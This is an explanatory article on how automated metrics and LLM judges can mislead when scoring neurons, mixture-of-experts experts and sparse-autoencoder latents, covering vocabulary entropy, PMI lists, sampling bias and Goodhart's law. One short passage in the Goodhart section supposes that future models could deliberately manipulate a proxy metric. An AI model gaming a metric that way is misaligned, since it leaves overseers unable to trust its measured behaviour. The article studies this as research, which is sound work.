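# How LLM judges and automated metrics can mislead in the evaluation of model components

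## What do metrics and LLM judges claim to measure in a model component?

Large language models are neural networks that predict text, and interpretability research tries to find out what their parts do, often by scoring the parts one at a time. Some scores are statistics: vocabulary entropy is low when a few words make up most of what a part responds to, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) ranks words by how much more often they occur with the part than chance would predict. Other scores come from an LLM judge, a second language model that researchers prompt to rate a part or to predict its behaviour from a written description. All of these scores are proxy metrics. Researchers use them because the target property, which is what they want to know about the part, is hard to observe directly. A score is informative only to the extent that it tracks the target property, and a correctly computed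 score can fail to do so.

### Neurons, experts and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a model may split "glutamine" so that "amine" is its own token. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its activations, which depend on the context. The token "bank" has different activations after "river" than after "savings".

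The smallest component that researchers score is the neuron, which is one number in the list that a feed-forward block computes. The feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In a simple case, a neuron's value would be large on tokens inside LaTeX code and near zero elsewhere. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, which is the main reason researchers look for other units.

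An expert is a whole feed-forward block. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output for a token x is y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its router weight, which is zero if the router did not pick that expert. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes an expert in layer 15 of the open model OLMoE-1B-7B that is active inside LaTeX formatting and pushes the model towards producing closing brackets.

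A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each unit of that dictionary is a latent, which many papers call a feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) shows a latent that responds to words of return and reversal, such as "circle back" and "regression".

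Nobody can read all of these components by hand. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports that current SAEs produce 10⁵ to 10⁷ latents per model. At five minutes each, a million latents would take one person about forty working years. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their automated pipeline can describe a million for 200 dollars. There are fewer experts in a mixture-of-experts model, but even the small research model in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2025) has 1,024 across four layers.

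### Few tokens, one meaning, a learned computation

Papers use "specialised" and "interpretable" for at least three properties of a component. The component may respond to few tokens. It may be monosemantic, meaning that it has one meaning a person can recognise. Or it may carry out a computation that the network learned in training. Some papers use the words even more loosely. For example, Ternovtsii and Bilak call their model interpretable because a reader can trace each routing decision to a similarity score, but they state that this does not explain what an expert computes.

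A latent that is active on only a few distinct tokens can still have more than one meaning. For example, a latent could be active only on "Tuesday" and on the closing brace in computer code, which are unrelated. A latent with a single meaning can also be active on many different tokens. McCann reanalysed 722 latents that human experts had labelled, and the most common label was "plural nouns", a single recognisable meaning that covers thousands of tokens.

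A latent with a single meaning does not necessarily reflect a learned computation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The latents tended to respond to one token or a handful. A latent that is active on only one word is easy to name, even though the network had learned nothing. In two of the three randomised versions, even the token embeddings were untrained. Heap and colleagues allow that a random network still preserves or amplifies sparse structure already present in its input, so an SAE may be describing a real process, though not one that training produced.

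A learned computation need not correspond to a short list of input tokens, or to any simple pattern in the input. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9b that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they could not find a simple description of the texts that activate it. Random weights would link a latent to such a theme only by chance. Herbst and colleagues expect something similar of experts with structural roles, which may receive tokens from any subject but still promote a specific few tokens. An evaluator who looked only at the incoming tokens would judge both components unspecialised.

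### From component to score

A typical automated evaluation collects evidence about a component, has a language model turn the evidence into a description, and then scores the description, and each step loses some information.

The choice of text causes the first losses at the evidence stage. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9b in stretches of 256 tokens. In the SAEs with 131,000 latents per layer, 15% never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. When they switched to a corpus closer to the SAEs' training data, the share that never activated fell to 1%, so a latent can look dead because the corpus lacks text that activates it.

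The choice of examples also affects both the description and its score. They gave their explainer model 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, and expect this to miss latents that depend on longer passages. Snippets from the very top of the activation range produced crisp descriptions that fitted the top but not the rest, while snippets spread evenly across the range could produce descriptions too broad to mean much. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that explanation scores, which measure how well a description predicts activity, were significantly lower on randomly chosen fragments than on a mix of random and top-activating ones.

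For experts, even the meaning of "active" is unclear. The router weight shows only that a token reached the expert, which may then have added almost nothing. Herbst and colleagues therefore rank texts by gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖₂, the size of the expert's weighted contribution to the model's internal state, and give the explainer the top 20. Other evaluations use a list of tokens as evidence. For example, Ternovtsii and Bilak gave LLM judges the ten tokens with the highest PMI for each expert. Such a list omits the surrounding text, the strength of each response and the expert's effect on the output.

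The description loses more, mostly because it is short. The labels in McCann's corpus average about three words, and 101 of the 722 latents carry the same label, "plural nouns". The annotators had left notes on some of these latents, for instance that one was active in algebra and another in several languages. An automated pipeline that keeps only the headline label loses such notes. The score then reduces what is left to one number. Herbst and colleagues, for example, had a scorer model sort ten texts that activated an expert from ten that did not, and summarised the result as an F1 score, which does not show whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

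Later steps in an evaluation cannot recover information that an earlier step dropped. If two experts behave differently but yield the same ten-word list, a judge that sees only the list has no basis for rating them differently. Vocabulary entropy is computed directly from token counts, so it avoids the loss that comes from writing a description, but any information missing from the evidence is still missing.

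### Goodhart's law

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to raise the score. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its usual wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

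*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In its basic model, someone cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and keeps whatever scores at least c on M. For model components, G is the target property, M is the proxy metric, and c is the minimum score for including a component in the paper.

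Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. Suppose that a judge's rating M equals the true quality G plus noise, and that researchers keep the hundred highest-rated of ten thousand latents. Some are selected because they are good and some because the judge overrated them, so their true quality is, on average, lower than their ratings. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with every inexact metric. The size of the effect depends on the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives only a very weak effect for normally distributed errors, but a negative correlation between metric and goal among the top scores when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which compares the regressional case to drafting basketball players on height alone, describes it as the easiest of the four types of Goodhart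 to overcome, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. An evaluator can do this if they know how noisy the judge is.

In extremal Goodhart, selecting on a metric leads to cases where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among experts that process plenty of text, lower vocabulary entropy may well go with clearer meaning. But the lowest values can belong to experts that the router almost never picks, because an expert that received only eight tokens can have handled at most eight different ones. A researcher who selects the experts with the lowest entropy will therefore get these rarely used experts along with the specialised ones. This could happen in practice, since 30 to 32% of the experts were dead in earlier configurations of Ternovtsii and Bilak's model.

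Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on the system instead of choosing among the components it already has. Suppose developers add a penalty on vocabulary entropy to the training objective. The router can lower the penalty by sending every comma to one expert and every "the" to another. Entropy falls, but the experts may be no more meaningful and may do no more interesting work. Authors draw the boundary of this variant differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be both long and good; picking longer answers then does not give better ones. It counts this as causal Goodhart although nobody has intervened. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify failures that come from selection alone as regressional or extremal.

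The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. If a laboratory had to show an auditor a high average explanation score, it could pad its dictionary with latents that each respond to a single word, since these are easy to describe. When a reward is attached, Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. The second party could also be a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* sets this possibility aside for the models it studied, which it describes as too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, but calls it entirely plausible for later models.

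### Misreading without optimisation

A metric can mislead without any of the four mechanisms. Heap and colleagues did not tune their random networks for interpretability, yet in many settings the SAEs trained on them got explanation scores similar to those for trained models. The mistake is to infer that the model learned what a description says because the description predicts when the latent is active. McCann invokes Goodhart's law for shared labels like "plural nouns", and it may apply to an automated explainer optimized to score well. But his evidence comes from human annotators who were not trying to maximize a score. They gave different latents the same label because there are far fewer short phrases than latents, and a reader who assumes that the phrase identifies the latent is mistaken.

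Someone who has misread a metric can correct the mistake by keeping the number and weakening the conclusion. That isn't enough once people have selected or trained on the metric, because doing so changes how the number relates to the target property, and a check made beforehand no longer shows that the metric is valid.

### Reliability, validity and null baselines

A score is reliable if it stays the same when arbitrary details of the measurement change, such as the random seed, the sample of texts, the wording of the prompt or the choice of judge. It is valid if it tracks the target property. A reliable score can still be invalid. For example, the number of letters in a component's most frequent token is almost perfectly reliable but useless as a measure of the component's meaning.

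Ternovtsii and Bilak found correlations of 0.84 to 0.93 between repeated LLM ratings and took them as validating their protocol, but these correlations are evidence of reliability. Low reliability limits validity because, if a score consists of a repeatable part plus independent random error and two runs of it correlate at r, its correlation with anything else can be at most √r, or about 0.92 when r is 0.84. Even high reliability doesn't guarantee any validity, since a judge given the same unrepresentative word list twice can make the same mistake both times.

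A null baseline is the score a metric gives when the target property is absent by construction, and the right baseline depends on the property. To test whether an expert prefers certain tokens, Herbst and colleagues simulate a random expert that draws the same number of tokens from the layer's overall mix. Sampling noise makes this random expert look somewhat specialised, so a real expert has to score higher than it does. This baseline doesn't test whether training produced the preference. To test that, Heap and colleagues use networks with random weights, in which a given word still enters as the same vector each time. They also use a control that removes this regularity by feeding the trained model fresh noise in place of every token's vector. A score well above the noise control can still reflect only regularities in the text, so an evaluator needs a gap between the trained network and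 the random ones before crediting the score to learning.

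## What does vocabulary entropy measure, and when does a low value mislead?

To measure an expert's vocabulary entropy, an evaluator runs a body of text through the model, records which tokens the router sends to the expert, and calculates p(v), the share of those tokens that are token v. The entropy is then

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary V. H is zero if the expert handles a single token, and log |V| if it handles every token in the vocabulary equally often. Dividing by log |V| puts the result between 0 and 1. Without that division the unit depends on the logarithm: bits for base 2, nats for base e. With H in nats, e^H is the number of equally common tokens that would have the same entropy, which is often easier to picture.

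Ternovtsii and Bilak report average vocabulary entropies between 0.330 and 0.416 for five models with 256 experts per layer and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If they divided the entropy by log 32,000, the lowest average corresponds to about 31 equally common tokens and the highest to about 75. In one matched pair of models, experts chosen by a cosine-similarity router averaged 0.330 and those chosen by a conventional linear router averaged 0.366. Ternovtsii and Bilak call the first group 10% more specialised.

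Other entropies in this literature describe the router instead. *MoRE* (2026) reports a "routing entropy" based on each expert's share of a layer's tokens, which is 1 when all experts carry the same load. An evaluator can't infer vocabulary entropy from routing entropy, because the load can be even whether every expert gets the same mix of tokens or each gets a few tokens of its own.

### Token entropy for neurons

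A neuron can respond to any token more or less strongly, whereas a router either sends a token to an expert or doesn't, so a neuron's entropy has to weight tokens by activation. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, do this for models that, in all layers but the last two, keep only the 64 largest activations at each position and set the rest to zero. For each token in the vocabulary, they add up the neuron's activations wherever that token occurs and divide by N, the length of the corpus. They then rescale these values to sum to 1 and take the entropy.

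They describe the value before rescaling as the neuron's mean response to the token, but a mean would require dividing by the number of times that token occurs, not by N. In the printed formula, N cancels in the rescaling and frequent tokens get more weight. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on a word that occurs once per million tokens, and 0.1 on "the", which occurs 50,000 times per million. The totals are 10 and 5,000, so the printed formula puts 99.8% of the weight on "the", whereas true means would put 99% on the rare word. Entropy is close to zero in both cases, but the neuron appears to respond mainly to a different word in each. The formula also requires non-negative activations, since a negative one could produce a negative probability.

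In an ordinary 24-layer model, Takahashi and colleagues found a token entropy of about 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers and 8 to 9 near the output. In their sparse models it stayed between 6 and 7, then rose sharply in the last two layers, where the limit of 64 active neurons doesn't apply. They interpret the lower values as stronger specialisation of individual neurons, but the limit probably accounts for part of the difference. It leaves the average neuron active on at most 6% of positions in a model with 1,024 neurons per layer and 3% in a model with 2,048. The wider model had the lower entropy. If a neuron's activity depends mostly on which token is present, being active on fewer positions usually means responding to fewer different tokens, which lowers entropy. Sparse activity doesn't always have this effect, because a neuron active on a random 3% of positions would, over a long enough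 text, have the same token distribution as the text.

The same paper adds a "semantic entropy", which is supposed to be low when the tokens that activate a neuron are related. It takes the tokens with a strong average response, calculates the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair, sorts the similarities into 1,000 bins weighted by token frequency, and takes the entropy of that histogram. The result is low when the similarities are close to each other, which can also happen when all the tokens are equally unrelated. A neuron that responds to two synonyms will normally get the same score as one that responds to two unrelated words of the same frequencies, because each has only one similarity to bin. The paper's steering experiment is better evidence of meaning. When Takahashi and colleagues raised the activation of a neuron they had labelled "work", the model wrote about a power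 plant, engines and a challenging project, though they show only one sample text for each neuron they steered.

### OLMoE's vocabulary specialisation

Ternovtsii and Bilak say that their vocabulary metric follows the framework of OLMoE, but OLMoE's metric is different. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, define the vocabulary specialisation of an expert E on a token x as

N(x, E) / N(x),

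the fraction of x's occurrences that the router sends to E. Entropy is based on how much of an expert's traffic a token makes up, and OLMoE's metric on how much of a token's traffic an expert receives.

Vocabulary entropy and the OLMoE score can give opposite results. An expert that handles only the word "the", but shares it evenly with 63 other experts, has an entropy of zero and an OLMoE score of 1.6%. An expert that receives every occurrence of 10,000 different words scores 100% on each of them, but its entropy can be as high as log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. In layer 7 of OLMoE-1B-7B, expert 43 is the top-ranked expert for every occurrence of "Armenian" and 95% of the occurrences of "Iraq". These percentages don't show how much of expert 43's traffic the two words make up. Expert 27 has the highest average specialisation of those Muennighoff and colleagues plot for that layer, at about 90%.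 It handles a large set of non-alphabetic tokens, including Cyrillic and Devanagari letters, so its entropy need not be low.

*FLAME-MoE* (2025) uses nearly the same definition as OLMoE and finds that the scores rise throughout pretraining. If tokens become more closely tied to particular experts while the load on each expert stays the same, the mutual information between tokens and experts rises, so vocabulary entropy has to fall on average, though not for every expert.

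### Two unrelated tokens beat 64 medical terms

Entropy depends only on the shares, not on which tokens they belong to. Replacing every token an expert handles with an unrelated token of the same share would not change H.

If the latent from the previous section that was active only on "Tuesday" and on the closing brace in computer code is active equally often on each, its entropy is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A latent that is active equally often on 64 medical terms has an entropy of log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Normalised for a vocabulary of 32,000, these values are 0.07 and 0.40. An evaluator who ranks latents from lowest entropy to highest will therefore place the polysemantic latent well above the medical one.

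A component that handles only commas has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, whether or not it does anything useful with them. Entropy also partly reflects how many words of a given kind exist. Ternovtsii and Bilak list one expert whose top tokens are "their", "its", "own" and "your", and another whose top tokens are "tropical", "Hurricane", "storm" and "cyclone". English has far fewer possessives than weather words, so the first expert would tend to have lower entropy even if both had equally clear roles.

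A token's meaning can also depend on its context. A component that is active only on "bank", in texts about both rivers and finance, has zero entropy but two meanings. Conversely, a component with a single function can have high entropy. The LaTeX expert that Herbst and colleagues found may be an example, because the token before a closing bracket can be a letter, a number or the end of a command. After labelling hundreds of experts automatically, they concluded that most carry out small linguistic or semantic tasks rather than specialise in a broad subject or process particular tokens. If they are right, the entropy of input tokens is a poor guide to what many experts do.

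Counting output tokens is a partial remedy. Muennighoff and colleagues calculate their metric both for the token the model is reading and for the token it is about to predict, and in later layers routing depends more on the predicted token. Calculating entropy both ways would probably identify the bracket expert, but it wouldn't help with an expert whose role is a topic or a verb tense, which many different tokens can express.

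### Rarely used experts look specialised

The examples above use an expert's true token shares. In practice, an evaluator has a sample and usually puts the observed shares straight into the formula. This plug-in estimate is too low on average. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) explains that the observed shares are right on average, but entropy is a concave function of them, so random errors in the shares lower it more than they raise it. With m possible tokens and n observations, the shortfall is about (m − 1)/(2n) nats.

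Suppose an expert handles 1,000 tokens equally often, so its true entropy is log 1,000 = 6.91 nats. With 5,000 observations, the plug-in estimate will be about 6.8 on average. With 500 it will be about 5.9, and no sample of 500 could give more than log 500, or 6.2. The estimates for two experts that behave identically can therefore differ by 0.9 nats because one receives ten times as many tokens, and the rarely used one will look specialised.

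On the normalised scale for 32,000 tokens, 0.9 nats is about 0.09, more than twice the gap between Ternovtsii and Bilak's two routers. This doesn't show that sampling caused the gap, because they trained both models with the same recipe and tested them on the same text. Comparisons between experts within one model are more doubtful. The training penalty applies only when an expert's average routing probability falls below 0.05% or rises above 0.40%, so one expert's average can be eight times another's without any penalty. Ternovtsii and Bilak also describe no correction for sample size.

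The bias can inflate published effects. Arora and colleagues recalculated the results of an earlier study on whether a noun's grammatical gender is associated with the adjectives people use with it. The study measured this association with mutual information, which is the entropy of the adjectives minus their entropy once the gender is known. The second entropy is estimated from smaller samples, so the plug-in estimate falls further below the true value and the difference comes out too large. A better estimator reduced the normalised association from 20.0% to 11.4% in Italian and from 20.5% to 10.5% in Spanish. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages. Ternovtsii and Bilak also report mutual information between tokens and experts, which carries the same risk because each expert's entropy is estimated from only that expert's share of the sample.

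### A random lookup table also gives low entropy

Any rule that assigns tokens to experts by token identity will lower vocabulary entropy, even if the assignment is random. For example, if a fixed table, or hash, randomly assigns each of 32,000 tokens to one of 256 experts, each expert gets about 125 different tokens. Its normalised entropy is then at most about log 125 / log 32,000 ≈ 0.47, although its tokens have nothing in common.

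Uneven word frequencies lower the entropy. Under Zipf's law, a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. An expert with the tokens at ranks 256, 512, 768 and so on would have a normalised entropy of about 0.37. If another expert happened to get the most common token in the language plus 124 tokens like these, its entropy would be about 0.02, and it would rank as the most specialised expert purely by chance.

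The value of 0.37 falls within the range that Ternovtsii and Bilak report for trained routers, 0.330 to 0.416, but the two aren't directly comparable because their measurements use four experts per token. A matching hash would also assign each token to four experts, so each expert would have about 500 different tokens. An expert's entropy would then be at most about 0.60, and about 0.46 if its tokens were evenly spaced in rank. The trained routers are below 0.46, so they may well concentrate tokens more than a hash would. Confirming this would require running the hash on the same text, because the result depends heavily on which experts receive the most common tokens.

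Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) trained real models this way in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replacing the learned router in one layer with a fixed table. With 8,008 tokens in the dictionary and 64 experts, each expert again had about 125 different tokens on average. To compare several ways of choosing the expert, they measured each model's perplexity on Reddit discussions; lower perplexity means better predictions.

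| How the layer chooses an expert | Perplexity | Different input tokens per expert |
|---|---|---|
| No choice (ordinary dense model) | 24.90 | No experts |
| Learned router (Switch Transformer) | 23.65 | Depends on training |
| Random table | 23.22 | About 125 |
| Table that groups similar tokens | 23.90 | About 125 on average |
| Table that separates similar tokens | 23.17 | About 125 |
| Previous token | 24.16 | No fixed limit |
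| Position in the text | 25.07 | No fixed limit |
| Next token, known in advance | 1.97 | No fixed limit |

The random table did better than the learned router, and grouping similar tokens was worse than separating them. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens need the finest distinctions, which a model can draw more easily if different experts handle those tokens. Whatever the reason, a layer can have low vocabulary entropy and predict text well even if no expert's tokens share a theme. But the learned router did better on Wikipedia text with a dictionary of about 268,000 tokens, reaching a perplexity of 31.76 compared with 32.32 for the hash.

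In a hash layer, a fixed table determines which tokens each expert receives, but training determines what the expert does with their activations, which depend on context. The low entropy comes from the table and would be the same before training, so it isn't evidence for or against a learned computation. OLMoE's metric has the same problem, because with one expert per token, every token in a hash layer scores 100% for its expert. The single-token latents of Heap and colleagues suggest that low token entropy also occurs in networks with random weights and no hash.

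The last row of the table is an extreme case of meaning outside the input token. Each expert there handles positions where the next token is on its list. The perplexity is so low because the choice of expert narrows the next token to those on its list. But many different tokens can come before the tokens on a list, so the entropy of an expert's input tokens could be high even though its role is precisely defined.

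### Equal samples, bias correction and nulls

Vocabulary entropy is still useful. It requires one pass through a text and no LLM judge, and anyone with the same counts will get the same number. If experts have received similar numbers of tokens, it clearly shows how strongly a few tokens dominate what each expert handles. Among Ternovtsii and Bilak's automated metrics, it also had the strongest correlation with LLM ratings of purity, though the correlation was modest.

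The simplest correction is to use equal sample sizes. An evaluator can draw, say, 500 tokens at random from the tokens each expert received, calculate the entropy, and average over many draws. The estimates will still be too low, but two experts with the same token distribution will now get the same value on average. The shortfall is larger for experts with broad vocabularies, so this method understates the differences between broad and narrow experts. The evaluator has to exclude experts with fewer than 500 tokens and should report how many there were.

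Estimators that correct the bias use all the data. The oldest, Miller and Madow's, adds (m − 1)/(2n) to the plug-in estimate, but m is unknown for a real expert. In the example with 1,000 tokens and 500 observations, about 394 different tokens should appear. Using 394 for m raises the estimate from 5.9 to 6.3, still well below the true value of 6.91. Chao and Shen's estimator uses the number of tokens that occur exactly once to estimate how much of the distribution is missing from the sample. About 300 tokens would occur once here, giving an estimate of about 7.0.

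Entropy is harder to estimate for real word frequencies, which are far from equal, than for equally likely tokens. When Arora and colleagues tested estimators on word frequencies from five languages, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives extra weight to words that a sample would probably miss, did best below about 2,000 observations but overestimated entropy in larger samples. At 10,000 observations, a Bayesian estimator by Nemenman and colleagues was the most accurate in all five languages. If some experts have a few hundred tokens and others have many thousands, there may therefore be no single estimator that is best for all of them. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) describes several further corrections.

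Another way to handle the sampling problem is to use a frequency-matched null, which compares each expert's entropy with that of a simulated random expert like the one Herbst and colleagues use. If the layer's overall mix consisted of the 1,000 equally common tokens, the null entropy for an expert with 500 observations would also be about 5.9, so the expert would no longer appear specialised. A random hash with the same number of experts per token is a stricter null because it gives the entropy that comes from sorting tokens by identity alone.

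A latent that responds equally to "Tuesday" and the closing brace has a vocabulary entropy of 1 bit, and so does a latent that responds equally to "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". Neither null can distinguish the two, so an evaluator has to look at which tokens they respond to.

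## Why can a PMI-ranked word list misdescribe a component?

An expert can handle thousands of different tokens, so an evaluator who wants to know what they have in common has to read a selection. The most frequent ones are often uninformative, because commas and "the" are so common in any text that they would appear near the top of the list for many experts. Pointwise mutual information corrects for this by comparing how often a token t and an expert e occur together with how often they would if the router ignored the token:

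PMI(t, e) = log [p(t, e) / (p(t) p(e))].

Since p(t, e) = p(t) p(e | t), the token's frequency cancels, leaving

PMI(t, e) = log [p(e | t) / p(e)],

where p(e | t) is the fraction of t's occurrences that the router sends to e, and p(e) is the fraction of all tokens that it sends there. PMI is zero if t goes to e exactly as often as tokens in general do. With logarithms to base 2, it rises by one bit each time that fraction doubles.

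Within one expert's list, p(e) is the same for every token, so PMI ranks tokens by p(e | t), the probability that token t is routed to expert e. This is the vocabulary specialisation measure from OLMoE. The ranking ignores how much of the expert's traffic each token makes up.

PMI also has a ceiling of −log p(e), because p(e | t) can't exceed 1. A token reaches this ceiling if all its occurrences go to e, whether it occurs once or a million times. The ceiling is higher for rarely used components. It is 8 bits for an expert that receives 0.4% of all tokens, 11 bits for one that receives 0.05%, and 13.3 bits for an SAE latent that is active on one token in 10,000. An evaluator who compares the average PMI of two lists will therefore tend to overrate the component that is active less often.

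### Ten tokens that cover 0.03% of an expert's traffic

Suppose a layer has 256 equally used experts, the router picks one expert per token, and an evaluator runs 10 million tokens through the model. Each expert handles about 39,000 tokens, and the maximum PMI is log₂ 256 = 8 bits. A token that occurs once and goes to expert e gets the full 8 bits. A token that occurs 10,000 times and goes to e 60% of the time gets log₂(0.6 × 256) = 7.26 bits. The one-off token ranks higher, although the frequent one makes up 15% of what the expert handles. Ten one-off tokens routed to e can fill a top-10 list while covering less than 0.03% of what it handles.

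Such a list is unreliable, because another 10 million tokens of text would contain different one-off tokens. It also gives no evidence of specialisation. Every one-off token has to go to some expert, so even a router that picked experts at random would produce lists headed by tokens with a PMI of 8 bits.

How often this happens depends on the size of the sample relative to the vocabulary. If the frequencies of 32,000 tokens follow Zipf's law, the rarest should occur about 29 times in a sample of 10 million tokens, and almost none will occur only once. In a sample of 250,000 tokens, about 8,300 would occur exactly once, or more than 30 per expert. These all tie at the ceiling, so which ten appear on the list depends on how the software breaks ties. When the router picks four experts per token, the ceiling falls to 6 bits, but a token that occurs only once can then top four lists.

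A larger sample makes the list more reliable but not necessarily more valid. Suppose ten tokens each occur 100 times and the router always sends them to expert e. The evaluator can be confident that this pattern is real, and the same ten tokens will probably top the list in the next sample. But they make up only 2.6% of the expert's traffic, so a reader who takes them as a description of the expert is mistaken, however large the sample.

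The coverage problem is less serious for components that are rarely active. If a latent is active on only 20 tokens in the sample, a list of ten tokens that each occur once covers half of its activity, though 20 tokens give the evaluator very little evidence about the latent.

People who work with word associations have long known about the bias. Role and Nadif (2011), in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*, repeat an example from a textbook on search engines. The words most strongly associated with "tropical" in a news collection include "trmm", "itto", "ortuno" and "kuroshio". The collection also contained "forest", "rain" and "island", which would be far more useful to someone searching for documents about the tropics.

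The mutual information between tokens and experts is the average PMI over all token-expert pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs. A token that occurs only once adds almost nothing to this average, because its weight is one in 10 million. A top-10 list ignores these weights, so that token takes up as much of the list as a token the expert receives 6,000 times.

### What the corrections change, and what they cost

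The table shows several alternatives applied to four tokens in the example with 256 experts and 10 million tokens. The fourth token is "the", which goes to this expert about twice as often as expected by chance.

| | Occurs once, always goes to e | Occurs 100 times, always goes to e | Occurs 10,000 times, 60% go to e | "the": occurs 500,000 times, 0.8% go to e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of e's traffic | 0.003% | 0.26% | 15.4% | 10.2% |
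| PMI (bits) | 8.00 | 8.00 | 7.26 | 1.03 |
| Normalised PMI | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| PMI² | −15.3 | −8.6 | −3.4 | −10.3 |
| PMI³ | −38.5 | −25.2 | −14.1 | −21.5 |
| Smoothed PMI, up to a constant | 8.00 | 9.66 | 10.58 | 5.77 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 11 | 1,100 | 54,000 | 1,800 |

Normalised PMI (NPMI) divides PMI by −log p(t, e). Its maximum is 1, which requires t to go only to e and e to receive nothing else. The one-off token has p(t, e) = 1/10,000,000, so its NPMI is 8/23.3, or 0.34. The frequent token's NPMI is 7.26/10.7, or 0.68. Normalising reverses their order because −log p(t, e) is the sum of −log p(e) and −log p(t | e), where p(t | e) is the token's share of the expert's traffic. Tokens with a tiny share therefore have a large denominator.

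In practice, NPMI may not help much. Role and Nadif ranked 70,922 pairs of words from the category names of French Wikipedia by PMI and by NPMI, and the two rankings were nearly the same. For example, the French words for "song" and "single" occurred together about nine times as often as "basidiomycota" and the word for "mushroom", but the mushroom pair still had the higher NPMI, 0.92 to 0.91. They had already removed words that occurred in fewer than 100 documents, so their data contained no words as rare as a token that occurs only once. NPMI can also rank a rarer token higher for an expert. A token that occurs 100 times and always goes to expert e has an NPMI of 0.48, while one that occurs 1,000 times and goes to e 30% of the time has an NPMI of 0.42, although e receives it three times as often.

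PMI² and PMI³ put more weight on frequency by raising p(t, e) to the second or third power inside the logarithm. Since p(t, e)² / (p(t) p(e)) equals p(e | t) × p(t | e), PMI² is the log of the product of OLMoE's score and the token's share of the expert's traffic, so a token needs both to rank highly. PMI³ weights frequency so heavily that general words rise to the top. Role and Nadif found that the words most associated with "football" were "midfielder", "midfielders" and "cornerbacks" by PMI, but "league", "clubs" and "england" by PMI³. In the table, PMI³ ranks "the" above a token that always goes to this expert.

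*Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015) smooths the frequencies instead. It raises each context word's count to the power of 0.75 and rescales the results into probabilities that sum to 1. This makes rare words seem more common than they are, which lowers their PMI. Applied to tokens and experts, the method adds a quarter of the log of a token's count, plus a constant, to its PMI. A token that occurs 10,000 times gains 3.3 bits relative to one that occurs once and goes to the expert, and ranks above it if more than 10% of the common token's occurrences go to that expert.

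Levy and colleagues found that smoothing improved PMI-based word vectors by an average of more than three points per task in tests of word similarity and analogy. They suspect smoothing partly fixes PMI's bias towards rare words. But the exponent of 0.75 comes from work on word embeddings, and a different value might suit experts better. Smoothing also does little to lower the ranking of tokens that occur only a few times. A token that occurs 16 times and goes to the expert 40% of the time gets 7.7 bits, which still ranks it below the one-off token.

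Another approach is to down-weight pairs that involve rare words, as Recchia and Nulty do in *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association*. A simple way for experts is to multiply PMI by n/(n + 1), where n is the token's count. That halves the score of the token that occurs once, to 4 bits. But a token that occurs ten times and always goes to the expert still gets 7.27 bits, just above the 7.26 of the token with 10,000 occurrences.

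The most common remedy is a minimum count. Levy and colleagues ignored words with fewer than 100 occurrences in a corpus of 1.5 billion tokens, which left 189,533 words. In a sample of 250,000 tokens that follows Zipf's law, the same minimum would leave only about 230 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, fewer than one per expert. A minimum count can also hide what an expert does. The OLMoE expert that handles Cyrillic and Devanagari letters could lose much of its list if the sample were mostly English.

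The log-likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence for an association is, while PMI measures how strong the association is. To calculate it, an evaluator sorts all positions in the text into four groups, depending on whether the token is t and whether it goes to e. The ratio is

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E),

where O is the number of positions in a group and E is the number one would expect if t and e were independent. The one-off token scores 11 and the frequent one 54,000.

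A score of 11 would be significant at the 0.1% level in a single test, but it means nothing here, because under a random router every token that occurs once would get the same score with whichever expert received it. G² also grows with the amount of data, so a weak preference for a very common token can outrank an exclusive preference for a rarer one. In the table, "the" scores 1,800 and the token that occurs 100 times scores 1,100. G² is also high for tokens that an expert receives unusually rarely, so the evaluator has to filter those out.

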